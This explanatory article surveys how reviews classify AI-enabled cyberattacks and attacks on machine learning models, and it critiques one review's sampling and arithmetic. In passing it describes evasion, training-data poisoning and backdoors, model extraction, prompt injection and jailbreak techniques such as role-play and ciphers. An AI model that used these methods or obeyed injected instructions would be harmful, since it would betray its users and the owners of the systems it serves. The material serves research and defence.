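# Which AI-enabled attacks researchers study, and how well machine learning models are studied for their own robustness

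## What kinds of attack involve AI, and what does robustness mean?

Attackers use artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool, and they also attack AI systems themselves. Most of the AI systems they attack are machine learning models, which are programs that derive their behaviour from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, face recognition, malware scanners and chatbots all run on such models. Reviews that sort studies by category and lists of papers about attacks on models give opposite pictures of what researchers study, so it matters how the categories are defined.

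### AI as tool and AI as target

Phishing is the use of a fraudulent message to get a password, money or access from the person who receives it. When a language model writes the message, such as a fluent note claiming to be from the reader's bank and asking for a password, the attack is AI-enabled, because the attacker uses AI as a tool against the reader. A sender might also reword a phishing email by hand until the company's phishing detector, a machine learning model, scores it as harmless and lets it through. This is an attack on a model, because it works by making the detector fail, even though the sender used no AI. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies attacks on models and the defences against them.

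Surveys use different names for this distinction. *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) divides "offensive AI" into adversarial machine learning and attacks that use AI. It illustrates the latter with the case of an employee who transferred 25.6 million US dollars after a video conference in which every other participant, including the chief financial officer, was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (Girhepuje, Verma and Raina, 2024) divides its material into "offensive using AI" and "offensive against AI".

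Defenders use AI too, which complicates the division. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names three areas in the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines for organisations: securing AI systems, thwarting AI-enabled attacks, and using AI for defence. The draft shows these areas as overlapping circles, and research on phishing illustrates the overlap. *A systematic literature review of large language models in phishing attack generation* (Sivaneswaran, Hewage and colleagues, 2026) covers both language models that write phishing messages and language models that detect them, and attackers can try to fool the detectors.

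### The categories that reviews use

*Strengthening Security Awareness in the Era of Artificial Intelligence-Based Cyber Threats* (Patria, Amir and colleagues, 2026) sorts the threats found in 30 articles into six categories. Other reviews use much the same categories but split and merge them differently.

| Category | What the attacker does | Usual role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering and phishing | Manipulates a person into revealing a secret, paying money or granting access | Tool: writes and personalises the messages |
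| Impersonation with synthetic media | Imitates a real person's face or voice | Tool: generates the audio, images or video |
| Malware and ransomware | Runs harmful software on the victim's device; ransomware locks the data until the victim pays | Tool: writes or disguises the code |
| Service disruption | Overwhelms a system, often with traffic from many machines at once, so that legitimate users cannot reach it | Tool: adapts the attack as it runs |
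| Automated attack campaigns | Carries out a whole attack at speed and scale with little human direction | Tool: produces and runs the steps |
| Attacks on models | Makes a model misjudge, leak information or give up a copy of itself | Target |

These headings are a loose convention. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) uses four main categories (synthetic media, adversarial attacks, automated malware and social engineering) and has no separate category for service disruption. It lists a 25-million-dollar deepfake video call in Hong Kong under social engineering, but a reader of the table above might well look for it under impersonation.

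The term "AI-based" is also used loosely. Erukude and colleagues include WannaCry, ransomware that infected more than 300,000 computers in 2017, but they describe a worm that spread by itself through a software flaw, which requires no machine learning. Patria and colleagues count malware on the personal devices that staff bring to work, and a form of service disruption that exploits the limits of human attention. The total for one of these categories is therefore the number of studies that touch on a theme, some of which may not examine anything that AI does.

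### Attacks on models

The vocabulary for attacks on models is more settled. The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen, what the attacker wants to damage, and what the attacker knows and controls.

*Evasion* means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. If *f* is the model, *x* the original input and *δ* a small change, the attacker looks for a *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*). An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate which change to each pixel of an image pushes the answer furthest in the wrong direction. One who can only submit inputs and see the answers must use trial and error, but Vassilev and colleagues note that recent methods typically need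 fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model and build an adversarial example on it, which often works on the real target too. Researchers have also misled models with physical objects, using printed spectacle frames against face recognition and black and white stickers against a road-sign classifier.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The aim may simply be to make the model perform badly. Poisoning can also create a *backdoor*, which makes the model respond in a particular way to a trigger the attacker chooses. In the first published backdoor attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of the researchers' choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Poisoning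 also happens outside the laboratory. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to change what Gmail's spam filter had learned to block.

Other attacks aim to steal a model or learn about its training data. *Model extraction* means copying a model by studying its answers or its hardware, for instance the electromagnetic signals that a chip gives off while it computes. The copy is seldom exact, but the attacker usually needs only a model that performs about as well on the same task. Extraction is often preparation for another attack, since an attacker can use a good copy to calculate adversarial examples. *Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in the training data. A simple method is to check the model's error on that record. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it learns from, so a record with unusually low error was probably among them.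 If the training data came from patients with a rare disease, correctly identifying a person's record as part of it reveals their diagnosis.

Language models introduced further attacks. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that it follows them instead of its user. This works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as text. The user is commonly the victim. For example, an assistant built into an email program might read a malicious message and forward private mail to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues call hidden instructions of this kind indirect prompt injection, and they use "direct prompt injection" when the user types the overriding instructions. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained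 it to refuse. Some users ask the model to play a character without scruples, while others put the request into a cipher or an uncommon language that the safety training did not cover.

Researchers agree less on the limits of the field. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial machine learning" for attacks that exploit the statistical nature of a model, and leave attacks on the platform around it to conventional security. Mehra and colleagues use a broader definition that includes flooding a model with traffic until its service degrades.

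### Cases that fit two categories

Some attacks fit two categories. For example, a malicious file altered to pass an AI scanner is both malware and an evasion attack on the scanner. The attacker adds or rearranges parts of the file until the scanner's model scores it as harmless. If the attacker uses AI to find these changes, AI is both the tool and the target. Altering malware is harder than altering a picture because the changed file must still run and do its damage, but researchers have built working Android malware of this kind. They have also found a universal evasion for the malware detector of the security company Cylance, a general method that doesn't have to be tailored to each file.

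The category reviewers choose for a study can hide the fact that it involves an attack on a model. Patria and colleagues describe phishing content that attackers subtly alter with adversarial machine learning so that security systems miss it. If the security system is a model, this is an evasion attack, but Patria and colleagues discuss it under automated campaigns rather than attacks on models.

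Using a jailbroken chatbot to write phishing emails involves two attacks in sequence, with different victims. The first is the jailbreak, which defeats restrictions that the developer placed on the model. Vassilev and colleagues class it among attacks on models, under "misuse enablement". The second is the phishing email, an AI-enabled attack on the person who receives it. A criminal who runs a model without restrictions can produce the same email without attacking a model. A study that measures how often the jailbreak succeeds is about an attack on a model, while one that measures how many recipients click on the link is about an AI-enabled attack. A study that measures both can reasonably be placed in both categories.

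### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A model can be accurate without being robust. For example, a phishing detector that judges 99 out of every 100 messages correctly may be accurate enough for ordinary mail, but an attacker looks for a message that the detector misjudges and sends it to everybody.

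Accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) equals the correct answer *y*. Robust accuracy, which measures resistance to evasion, is the share for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every permitted change *δ*, usually every change up to some fixed size. An input counts as a failure if even one permitted *δ* produces a wrong answer, so robust accuracy describes the worst case rather than the average case that accuracy describes. Improving one can harm the other. Training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels makes it harder to evade, but usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs. For malware and phishing, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it should be permitted, since an attacker can alter a file as much as they like as long as it still works.

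Models can also fail without being attacked. After the outbreak of COVID-19, people who searched for "coronavirus" mostly wanted news of one disease, so a search model trained on older queries could lose accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues place such faults, including plain inaccuracy, outside adversarial machine learning. Everyday usage of "robustness" is less strict. Girhepuje and colleagues describe a tool called AugLy that assesses "robustness" by turning pictures into memes or laying emojis over them, much as people do on social media. A model can pass such a test and still fail against an attacker who searches for the worst possible alteration, so a paper with "robustness" in its title may contain no attack.

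Robustness against one attack does not carry over to the rest. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training record, protects against membership inference. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model.

Resilience is broader than robustness because it also includes the surrounding system's ability to detect, limit and recover from a successful attack. An email assistant is robust if it ignores an instruction hidden in a message. The system around it is resilient if, even when the assistant obeys the instruction, it cannot forward anything without the user's approval. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that designers assume a model will produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it, and that they limit the harm by, for example, dividing the work among several models with different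 permissions. They also describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that sent the pages it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. These changes made the detector less certain, but the pages still went to the analysts for review.

### From a search string to a table of counts

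A systematic review finds and selects studies by a stated, repeatable procedure, and many reviewers report theirs according to a guideline called PRISMA. Patria and colleagues' review shows the usual steps. They began with a search string, the exact combination of keywords with which a review queries its databases. Theirs required the phrase "security awareness", together with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and at least one of the words threat, risk, attack and cybercrime. An article that never mentions security awareness could not match it, whatever else the article is about. Six databases returned 1,232 articles. The reviewers removed 3 duplicates and another 791 articles that broke their formal rules, which admitted only open-access work in English from 2021 to 2025 and no earlier literature reviews. Reading titles and abstracts eliminated 320 more and left 178 for full reading. Of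 these, 30 survived a quality check of six questions, one of which was whether the study discusses factors of security awareness. (The published figures do not quite add up: taking 3 and 791 from 1,232 leaves 438, but the review gives 498 at that point.)

The reviewers then read each remaining study, note which threats it discusses, group the threats into categories and list the studies beside each category. Each category's count is the number of studies in its row. In Patria and colleagues' table, six studies appear in two rows each, so the counts add up to more than the number of separate studies.

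## What do reviews find when they count studies of AI-enabled attacks by category?

In Patria and colleagues' tally, phishing is far ahead of every other threat. Their 30 studies date from 2021 to 2025, about two-thirds of them from the last two years, and come from Scopus, ScienceDirect, IEEE Xplore, Taylor & Francis, ProQuest and Sage Journals. Of the 30, 21 discuss social engineering and phishing. Malware and ransomware have 5 studies, impersonation 4, service disruption 2, automated attacks 2, and attacks on models only 1. The numbers add up to 35 because some studies count twice. (The list of references beside the phishing category has 20 entries, one fewer than the tally.)

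Other reviewers have counted studies by attack phase, AI method or topic. Most did not find that phishing was the most studied attack, but nearly all found little research on attacks on models or gave such attacks no category of their own.

### Inside the phishing tally

Much of the work in Patria and colleagues' phishing category is about the people who receive the messages, including two studies whose subjects don't depend on whether AI wrote the message. Baltuttis and Teubner tracked readers' eye movements to learn how warning signs affect their ability to recognise phishing emails. Tinubu and colleagues made PHISHGEM, a mobile game that teaches players about phishing techniques.

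Some studies in the category do examine AI as a tool. Bethany and colleagues compared phishing emails written by language models with ones written by security professionals, in an experiment at a public university with about 9,000 staff. Sivaneswaran and colleagues, whose review includes this experiment, report that recipients clicked the link in 12.72% of the AI-written emails and 10.11% of the others. They went on to enter data in 5.12% and 3.56% of cases, respectively.

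The only study in the category of attacks on models is by Grosse and colleagues. Patria and colleagues cite its finding that people working in IT security were especially concerned about backdoors, evasion and membership inference.

Patria and colleagues also counted the strategies that the 30 studies propose for raising security awareness. Education and training appear in 23 studies, games and simulations in 12, policy and management support in 9, and technical controls in 8. Psychological approaches and collaboration between institutions appear in 5 each, and legal frameworks in 4. The most common remedy in this sample, teaching people to recognise an attack, is much better suited to phishing than to poisoned training data.

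Patria and colleagues conclude from their tally of threats that there is a "critical gap" in research, particularly on the resilience of AI models themselves, and that automated attacks are also neglected. This conclusion follows only if their sample resembles research on AI threats in general, but they chose studies that address security awareness.

### Counting by phase of attack

Guembe, Azeta and colleagues (2022) counted studies differently in *The Emerging Threat of Ai-driven Cyber Attacks*. Their review is now mainly of historical interest because it covers work from 2014 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. They searched ACM, arXiv, Scopus, Springer, MDPI, IEEE Xplore, the proceedings of the Black Hat security conference and other sources, and found 936 papers. After removing 417 duplicates and 309 papers with irrelevant titles, they read the remaining 210 and kept 46.

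They sorted what they found by the "kill chain", a model that divides an attack into successive phases so that defenders can look for a place to interrupt it. Their version has six phases:

- In *reconnaissance*, the attacker gathers information about the target. This phase has 11% of the AI techniques they identified.
- In *access and penetration*, the attacker gets past passwords and similar barriers. It has 56%.
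- In *delivery*, the attacker gets harmful software or links to the victim unnoticed. It has 9%.
- In *exploitation*, the attacker takes advantage of weaknesses in the system. It has 12%.
- In *command and control*, the attacker directs the software that is now inside. It also has 12%.
- In *action on objectives*, the attacker does the intended damage. No technique falls here.

These percentages count each use of an AI technique, such as a particular type of neural network, separately. The 56% represents 19 uses from 13 entries in Guembe and colleagues' table for the access and penetration phase. Eight of the entries are programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites show to tell people from machines. Three are about guessing or stealing passwords, one is about phishing and one is about writing fake reviews. Lee and Yim tried seven algorithms for predicting passwords from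 keystrokes, which account for 7 of the 19 uses. If each entry is counted once instead, access and penetration still leads, but its share falls to half, or 13 of the 26 entries across all phases.

PassGAN, by Hitaj and colleagues, is typical of the research in this phase. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One generates passwords, and the other learns to distinguish them from real leaked passwords. Feedback from the second network improves the first until its passwords resemble the ones people choose. After training on one leaked list, PassGAN matched 24.2% of the 43 million unique passwords in a LinkedIn leak that it had not been trained on.

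This review includes attacks on models but does not count them separately. Guembe and colleagues list "AI model manipulation" among the attack types in access and penetration, and they put evasion attacks under delivery. Hu and Tan, for example, used a GAN to generate malware that gets past machine learning detectors whose inner workings the attacker does not know. Bahnsen and colleagues built DeepPhish, which learns from web addresses that succeeded in earlier phishing campaigns and generates new ones designed to escape AI detection. They reported that it raised one attacker's success rate from 0.69% to 20.9% and another's from 4.91% to 36.28%. The percentages for each phase do not show these cases, in which AI is both the tool and the target.

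Guembe and colleagues found that researchers had built and evaluated 63% of the attack tools, built another 12% without evaluating them, and only proposed the remaining 25%. Guembe and colleagues still thought that security researchers had paid too little attention to AI-enabled attacks, although this part of the field appears well covered in Patria and colleagues' count.

Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2023) also followed the steps of an attack in *SoK: The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*. An SoK, or systematization of knowledge, is a security paper that organises existing research. Five academic groups divided up the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and searched the literature for ways AI has improved or could improve each one. They identified 33 capabilities in seven groups: automation, campaign resilience, credential theft, exploit development,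 information gathering, social engineering and stealth. Each capability counts once however many papers describe it, so the list shows the variety of attacks, not how much research there is on each.

Mirsky and colleagues noted that a lot of recent work had covered attacks against AI systems, which is close to the reverse of what Patria and colleagues concluded. They set out to examine what else an attacker with AI can do.

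### Counting methods and targets

In a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject, Al-Azzawi, Doan and colleagues (2025) looked for AI methods that red teams could use. Red teams imitate attackers, with permission, to test an organisation's defences. For the review, *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks*, they searched Google Scholar and the Finnish library service Finna in mid-2023, screened about 470 records, and kept nine articles and two books from 2015 to 2023.

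The most common AI method in the 11 works reviewed is long short-term memory, a type of neural network that handles sequences such as text, which 5 works mention. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) appear in 4, as do support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into classes. The most common target is general data, such as health, financial and government records, which 4 works mention. Web addresses appear in 3, social media profiles in 2, passwords in 2, and the details of computer systems in 1.

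None of the target categories covers machine learning models, although "poisoning attacks" was one of the search terms. Phishing has no category either, because it is a way of attacking and not a target, but phishers use both web addresses and social media profiles. The totals also overlap with older ones, because Guembe and colleagues' review is among the 11 works. That review alone adds one to the counts for 13 of the methods and 3 of the 5 targets.

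*SoK: On the Offensive Potential of AI* (Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2024) applied one set of criteria to 95 research papers, 38 briefings from security industry events, the answers of 549 people with varied backgrounds, and the opinions of 12 experts. By combining these sources, it identified harmful uses of AI that earlier work had overlooked. Even a complete count of academic papers would miss attacks that only practitioners have described.

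### A topic model of more than 9,000 papers

The largest sample is in *Advancing cybersecurity and privacy with artificial intelligence*, by Achuthan, Ramanathan and colleagues (2024). They selected publications by the research fields that the Dimensions database assigns to each one, rather than using a search string. This gave them 11,733 publications from 2004 to 2023 under artificial intelligence, machine learning, and cybersecurity and privacy. They removed preprints, works in languages other than English and records with missing details, which left 9,352.

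Nobody could read that many papers closely, so Achuthan and colleagues had a program sort them by topic:

1. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A second algorithm shortens these lists while keeping similar texts close together.
3. A third finds dense clusters of texts and sets aside those that belong to none.
4. The program labels each cluster with words that are frequent inside it and rare elsewhere.

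The researchers tested topic counts from 4 to 20 and chose 14, which gave the most coherent and distinct clusters. Three experts then checked the keywords and representative papers of each topic and kept all 14.

Most of the topics are about defence. Detecting intruders in computer networks is the largest, with about 13% of the material, and another topic covers intrusion detection with support vector machines. Malware classification makes up around 10%. Federated learning, a way of training a model on many people's data without collecting it in one place, is third. Drone security and protection against service disruption make up 6% to 7% each.

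Adversarial machine learning accounts for 4% to 5% of the publications in Achuthan and colleagues' sample, or roughly 370 to 470. That is more than ten times the number in Patria and colleagues' entire review. Achuthan and colleagues interpret the small share as a sign that the field is either young or a niche within AI and cybersecurity.

The share may be too low, because related papers can fall into other clusters. For example, Achuthan and colleagues discuss a paper by Wei and colleagues as one of the leading papers under federated learning. Wei and colleagues propose a defence for deep learning systems against adversarial inputs, so a reader would expect to find their paper under adversarial machine learning.

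Phishing is not one of the 14 topics. The sample must include papers about it, since phishing detection is an established use of machine learning, but they did not form their own cluster. The reviewers set out to map how AI contributes to security, so it is unsurprising that detection dominates.

### Reviews of a single category

Some reviewers cover only one category, so they can describe the research within it. Sivaneswaran and colleagues reviewed work on language models and phishing, searching IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect, the ACM Digital Library, Web of Science and Scopus for studies from January 2023 to April 2025. They found 142 records and kept 66 after removing duplicates and applying their criteria, 50 after reading the abstracts, and 36 after reading the full texts. Of those 36 studies, 3 date from 2023, 27 from 2024 and 6 from the first months of 2025.

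Sivaneswaran and colleagues list the language models each study used. Their lists include 10 studies that used the models to generate phishing and 20 that used them to detect it, with 2 studies in both groups. Even in research on AI and phishing, then, more studies cover defence than attack. Of the 10 studies on generation, 7 used the same product, ChatGPT.

Some of this research also involves attacks on models. The reviewers describe a study in which researchers had GPT-4o rephrase known scam emails and tested the new versions on three filters. Accuracy fell from 97.88% to 92.00% for Gmail's spam filter, from 96.75% to 89.75% for SpamAssassin, and from 95.88% to 93.00% for Proofpoint. Fairbanks and colleagues rewrote phishing emails without changing the malicious content, and hid prompt injections in the email headers, where the recipient would not see them. The attacks' success rates ranged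 from 19% to 98%, depending on the language model. A reviewer whose table has a single row for phishing would count both studies there, although both measure how well a detector withstands an attack.

Attacks on models also appear in a broader sample of work on manipulating people. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Shadow of Fraud*, collected 473 papers on social engineering and AI, published since 2000, from eight sources including Google Scholar and arXiv. They used software to sort keywords that tend to occur together into four groups, rather than counting papers by category. One group contains "deep learning", "adversarial examples" and "backdoor attacks". These keywords may have come in because the search terms included "fake content detection", and detectors of fake content are themselves models that an attacker can try to fool.

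*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews how researchers who use language models to attack computer systems discuss and justify the ethics of their work.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reviews 81 papers on attempts to have language models do penetration testing, which is breaking into a system with the owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Two of its authors independently labelled each paper by its main contribution and settled disagreements by discussion. Each paper therefore counts once, unlike in Patria and colleagues' tally.

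The largest of the survey's six categories, with 36 papers, covers agents that carry out all or several phases of a test and aren't limited to one kind of target. Another 8 papers are about agents for capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. Researchers now also use these competitions to train agents, rewarding them for each text they find.

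Only 2 of the 81 papers are about defence, in contrast to the research on phishing. In one approach to defence, the defender attacks the attacker's language model by exploiting its weaknesses.

### The counts compared

The table lists seven of these reviews. The reviews use different units, so the numbers in the third column can't be ranked against one another.

| Review | Sample | What the reviewers counted, and the largest group | Attacks on models |
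|---|---|---|---|
| Patria and colleagues | 30 studies, 2021–2025; six databases | Studies that discuss a threat: phishing and social engineering, 21 | 1 study |
| Guembe and colleagues | 46 papers, 2014–2021; seven named sources and others | Uses of AI techniques by phase: access and penetration, 56% | No separate count; cases under access and delivery |
| Al-Azzawi and colleagues | 11 works, 2015–2023; Finna and Google Scholar | Works that mention a method or target: long short-term memory, 5; general data, 4 | Not among the targets |
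| Achuthan and colleagues | 9,352 publications, 2004–2023; Dimensions | Share of each topic: intrusion detection, about 13% | About 4–5% |
| Yu and colleagues | 473 papers, 2000–2024; eight sources | Keywords that occur together: four groups, no tally of papers | Keywords in one group |
| Sivaneswaran and colleagues | 36 studies, January 2023–April 2025; five databases | Studies by use of language models: detecting phishing, 20 | No separate count; cases under phishing |
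| *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* | 81 papers, up to 2026 | Papers by main contribution: general attack agents, 36 | Among the 2 papers on defence |

Attacks on models rank low in every review with a broad subject. Patria and colleagues count one study of them, Guembe and colleagues' phases and Al-Azzawi and colleagues' targets include no category for them, and they make up a small share of Achuthan and colleagues' topics. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guembe and colleagues and Al-Azzawi and colleagues studied how attackers use AI and had little reason to collect research on attacks against it. Achuthan and colleagues' figure is the most informative of the four because it amounts to hundreds of papers and their sample did not depend on a search for attackers' tools.

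Several reviews also list attacks on models under other headings. One puts evasion of malware detectors under delivery, another puts evasion of spam filters under phishing, and a third puts a defence against adversarial inputs under federated learning.

Phishing, by contrast, dominates only in Patria and colleagues' review. Only two of the works in Guembe and colleagues' tables concern phishing, and Achuthan and colleagues' program found no separate topic for it. Part of the difference may reflect a real change over time. Most of Patria and colleagues' studies date from 2024 and 2025, and Sivaneswaran and colleagues' yearly figures show that research on phishing with language models increased sharply in 2024, after the period covered by the two older samples. But this increase would not by itself explain why the other categories are small in Patria and colleagues' review.

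One review's count can be far smaller than the amount of research that exists. Patria and colleagues found 2 studies of automated attacks and named the subject as part of the research gap, but the penetration testing survey found 81 papers on language models in penetration testing alone.

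## Do these counts show what researchers study?

Counting papers shows what a field studies only if the papers are representative of the field. Patria and colleagues infer a critical gap in research on the resilience of AI models from a sample of 30 studies. Their review is a good test case because they published their search string, their criteria and the references behind their numbers. These show that they selected research about people, so their sample is a poor guide to how much research there is about models.

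### Selecting by security awareness

Patria and colleagues selected for security awareness at four stages. Their search string required the phrase "security awareness". When they read titles and abstracts, they excluded articles that did not discuss information security awareness. At the full-text stage they kept studies that discuss a strategy for raising it, and their quality check asked about the factors that influence it. Before counting any papers, they had also defined the outcome of interest as awareness and skills that help users detect "phishing, deepfakes, and AI-based attacks", so phishing was already part of the review's design.

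Research on security awareness measures what people know and do. *A Systematic Review of Residual Risk in Cybersecurity Awareness Training* covers 26 studies from 2008 to 2025 and measures the risky behaviour that persists after training and the knowledge that trainees still lack. In many of the studies, more than 10% of people remained susceptible to phishing after training, and knowledge gaps often exceeded 30%. Researchers who study evasion or poisoning typically measure a model's errors rather than trainees' behaviour, so they have little reason to use the phrase "security awareness", and the search would miss their papers.

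The awareness condition clearly favours phishing, but the effect of the formal rules, such as the restriction to open-access work in English, is harder to assess. These rules removed 64% of the articles that the search returned. They would distort the comparison between categories only if they removed a larger share of some categories than of others. Patria and colleagues don't break down the removed articles by topic, so we can't tell which categories the rules favoured, if any.

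The one study Patria and colleagues found on attacks on models fits this pattern. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, but did not attack a model or test a defence. They asked participants whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, which attacks they considered relevant and why, and how much they knew about the subject. The phrase "security awareness" appears in the introduction, which describes an earlier survey whose 83 participants had little of it. Although Patria and colleagues call this category neglected, the paper's abstract begins by acknowledging a "large body of academic work on machine learning security".

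### How many of the phishing studies involve an AI attacker?

The same selection shaped the phishing category. Patria and colleagues list 20 references there, and an attacker's use of AI is the subject of at least three:

- Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, ran the university experiment described in the previous section. In lateral phishing, the message comes from a compromised account inside the organisation.
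- Alahmed, Abadla and Al Ansari, in *Exploring the Potential Implications of AI-generated Content in Social Engineering Attacks*, consider what generative AI means for attempts to manipulate people.
- JosephNg, Chan and colleagues, in *User perceptions of artificial intelligence powered phishing attacks on Facebook's resilient infrastructure*, asked users about a tool that monitors certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The tool is meant to help against AI-powered phishing, a threat that worried many respondents.

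Even these studies are largely about people. Bethany and colleagues found that emails written by language models did about as well as professional writers' emails when the apparent sender was the recipient's supervisor, and significantly better when the message referred to current events. But they also compared departments and job roles, and found that student workers were the most likely to click and to enter data. They then gave a questionnaire to 34 people who had entered data, whose answers pointed to the sender's identity, the message's relevance and its urgency. A study like this can pass an awareness filter and still examine how AI helps the attacker.

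Other studies in the category have a weaker connection to AI-enabled attacks. *Securing the remote office* (Angafor, Yevseyeva and Maglaras) is about awareness campaigns for people who work from home, and mentions as background that attackers use AI to write convincing messages. *Investigating the experience of social engineering victims* (Banire, Al Thani and Yang, 2021) studies the victims, and the AI in it is a tool that the researchers offered to users. *Gamification in workforce training* (Bitrián, Buil and colleagues, 2024) examines whether game elements improve employees' security behaviour and their confidence in their own abilities.

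None of the other 14 papers' titles refers to an attacker who uses AI. Three refer to defensive uses of AI: a chatbot that protects social media users from phishing, a generator of anti-phishing scenarios, and a comparison of language models as phishing detectors. A paper can cover more than its title suggests, so at least three studies are about AI-enabled phishing. If the number is exactly three, studies of AI-enabled phishing outnumber studies of attacks on models by 3 to 1 in this sample, not 21 to 1.

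One quality criterion, whether each study identifies types of AI-based threats, should have prevented this, but a study could meet it with a sentence or two of background.

### Checking the arithmetic

Patria and colleagues count one more phishing study than their list of references includes. Counting each study once, the lists for all six categories include 28 of the 30 studies.

The other two appear only in a separate table of awareness strategies. One, by Brilingaitė and colleagues, is about assessing the risk that individual security workers pose, and has no threat category. The other, by Is, is about how security training that uses language models affects phishing defence, and may be the missing twenty-first phishing study. Another candidate is Ghazi-Tehrani and Pontell's *Phishing Evolves*, which Patria and colleagues put under impersonation and malware but, despite its title, not under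 phishing.

The yearly totals also add up to 31 studies, not 30. One phishing citation, "pratama et al.", matches a paper in the bibliography about a teaching method in Islamic education. Patria and colleagues probably meant a different Pratama, who built a prototype for teaching security awareness.

These errors make little difference to the ranking, since phishing would lead comfortably with 20, 21 or 22 studies. But individual decisions can greatly change the count of a small category. The category of attacks on models has only one study, so adding another would double its count and removing the one it has would reduce it to zero.

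### Chance and selection

A sample can misrepresent a field by chance or because of how the reviewers selected it. Statistics can put limits on the error due to chance. One of the 30 studies (3.3%) concerns attacks on models. Suppose the 30 were drawn at random from a much larger literature in which a share *p* of the papers concerns such attacks. A 95% confidence interval gives the values of *p* that are reasonably compatible with finding exactly one such paper.

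The upper limit is the share at which a draw of 30 would contain one such paper or none only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ + 30*p*(1 − *p*)²⁹ = 0.025

The solution is about 17%. The lower limit is the share at which a draw would contain at least one such paper only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.025

This gives a little under 0.1%, so the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%, which is a wide range for a claim about a research gap.

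The same method gives an interval of about 51% to 85% for the 21 phishing studies. This is far above the interval for attacks on models, so a larger sample chosen in the same way would very probably also show phishing in the lead. If only the three studies about AI attackers count, the interval for 3 in 30 is about 2% to 27%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for attacks on models. The sample is therefore too small to establish that awareness researchers study AI-enabled phishing more than attacks on models.

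These intervals account only for chance in which papers were sampled. They are calculated as if every paper in the literature was equally likely to enter the sample, which is not true if reviewers include only papers containing a phrase that is common in one kind of paper and rare in another. The following example uses invented numbers to show how large this effect can be.

| Invented example | Phishing | Attacks on models |
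|---|---|---|
| Papers that exist | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Share that match the search string | 10% | 0.1% |
| Papers that the search finds | 200 | 16 |

In this imaginary literature, 89% of the papers are on attacks on models and the rest are on phishing, but only 7% of the papers the search finds are on attacks on models. A reviewer who calculated a 95% interval from the 216 results would get about 4% to 12%, which is narrow but far below 89%. Searching more databases with the same string would produce a narrower interval around the same wrong figure.

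The relationship is simple multiplication:

ratio in the results = ratio in the literature × ratio of the match rates

In the example, the literature has 8 times as many papers on attacks on models as on phishing. The match rate for attacks on models is one hundredth of the rate for phishing, so the ratio in the results is 8 × 0.01 = 0.08, or 2 papers on attacks on models for every 25 on phishing.

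The same formula can be used to estimate the relative sizes of the two literatures from Patria and colleagues' ratio of 1 to 21. The estimate depends on how likely each kind of paper was to pass all their filters, which the tally alone doesn't show. If a paper on phishing was 21 times as likely to pass as a paper on attacks on models, the two literatures would be about the same size. If it was 100 times as likely, the literature on attacks on models would be nearly five times as large as the one on phishing. If the two kinds of paper were equally likely to pass, the phishing literature would be about 21 times as large.

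However, reviewers can estimate the match rates by collecting a few hundred papers in each category from another source, such as conference programmes, and checking how many match the string. If the rates differ greatly, they should change the string or avoid comparing the categories.

### What the tally supports

The tally supports the narrower conclusion that research on security awareness rarely deals with attacks on models. A study of whether engineers recognise poisoned data, or of a course that teaches them to, would probably use the phrase "security awareness" and meet the other criteria, so the search should have found it. Patria and colleagues found only one study of that general kind.

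This gap could matter, because the people who build models may know little about attacks on them. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 82% of participants reported knowledge of machine learning, but only 34.5% reported knowledge of security and 28.7% of adversarial machine learning. Participants who knew more about these attacks were also more concerned about them. Awareness researchers could test whether training makes people more concerned and whether greater concern leads them to protect their models better, which the survey can't show because it measured knowledge and concern at the same time.

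The tally does not support Patria and colleagues' broader claim about research on models' own resilience. Such research includes building attacks, designing defences and measuring how well models withstand attack. None of this work needs to involve anyone's awareness, so even a major advance could be published without changing the tally.

### What a count of the whole field would need

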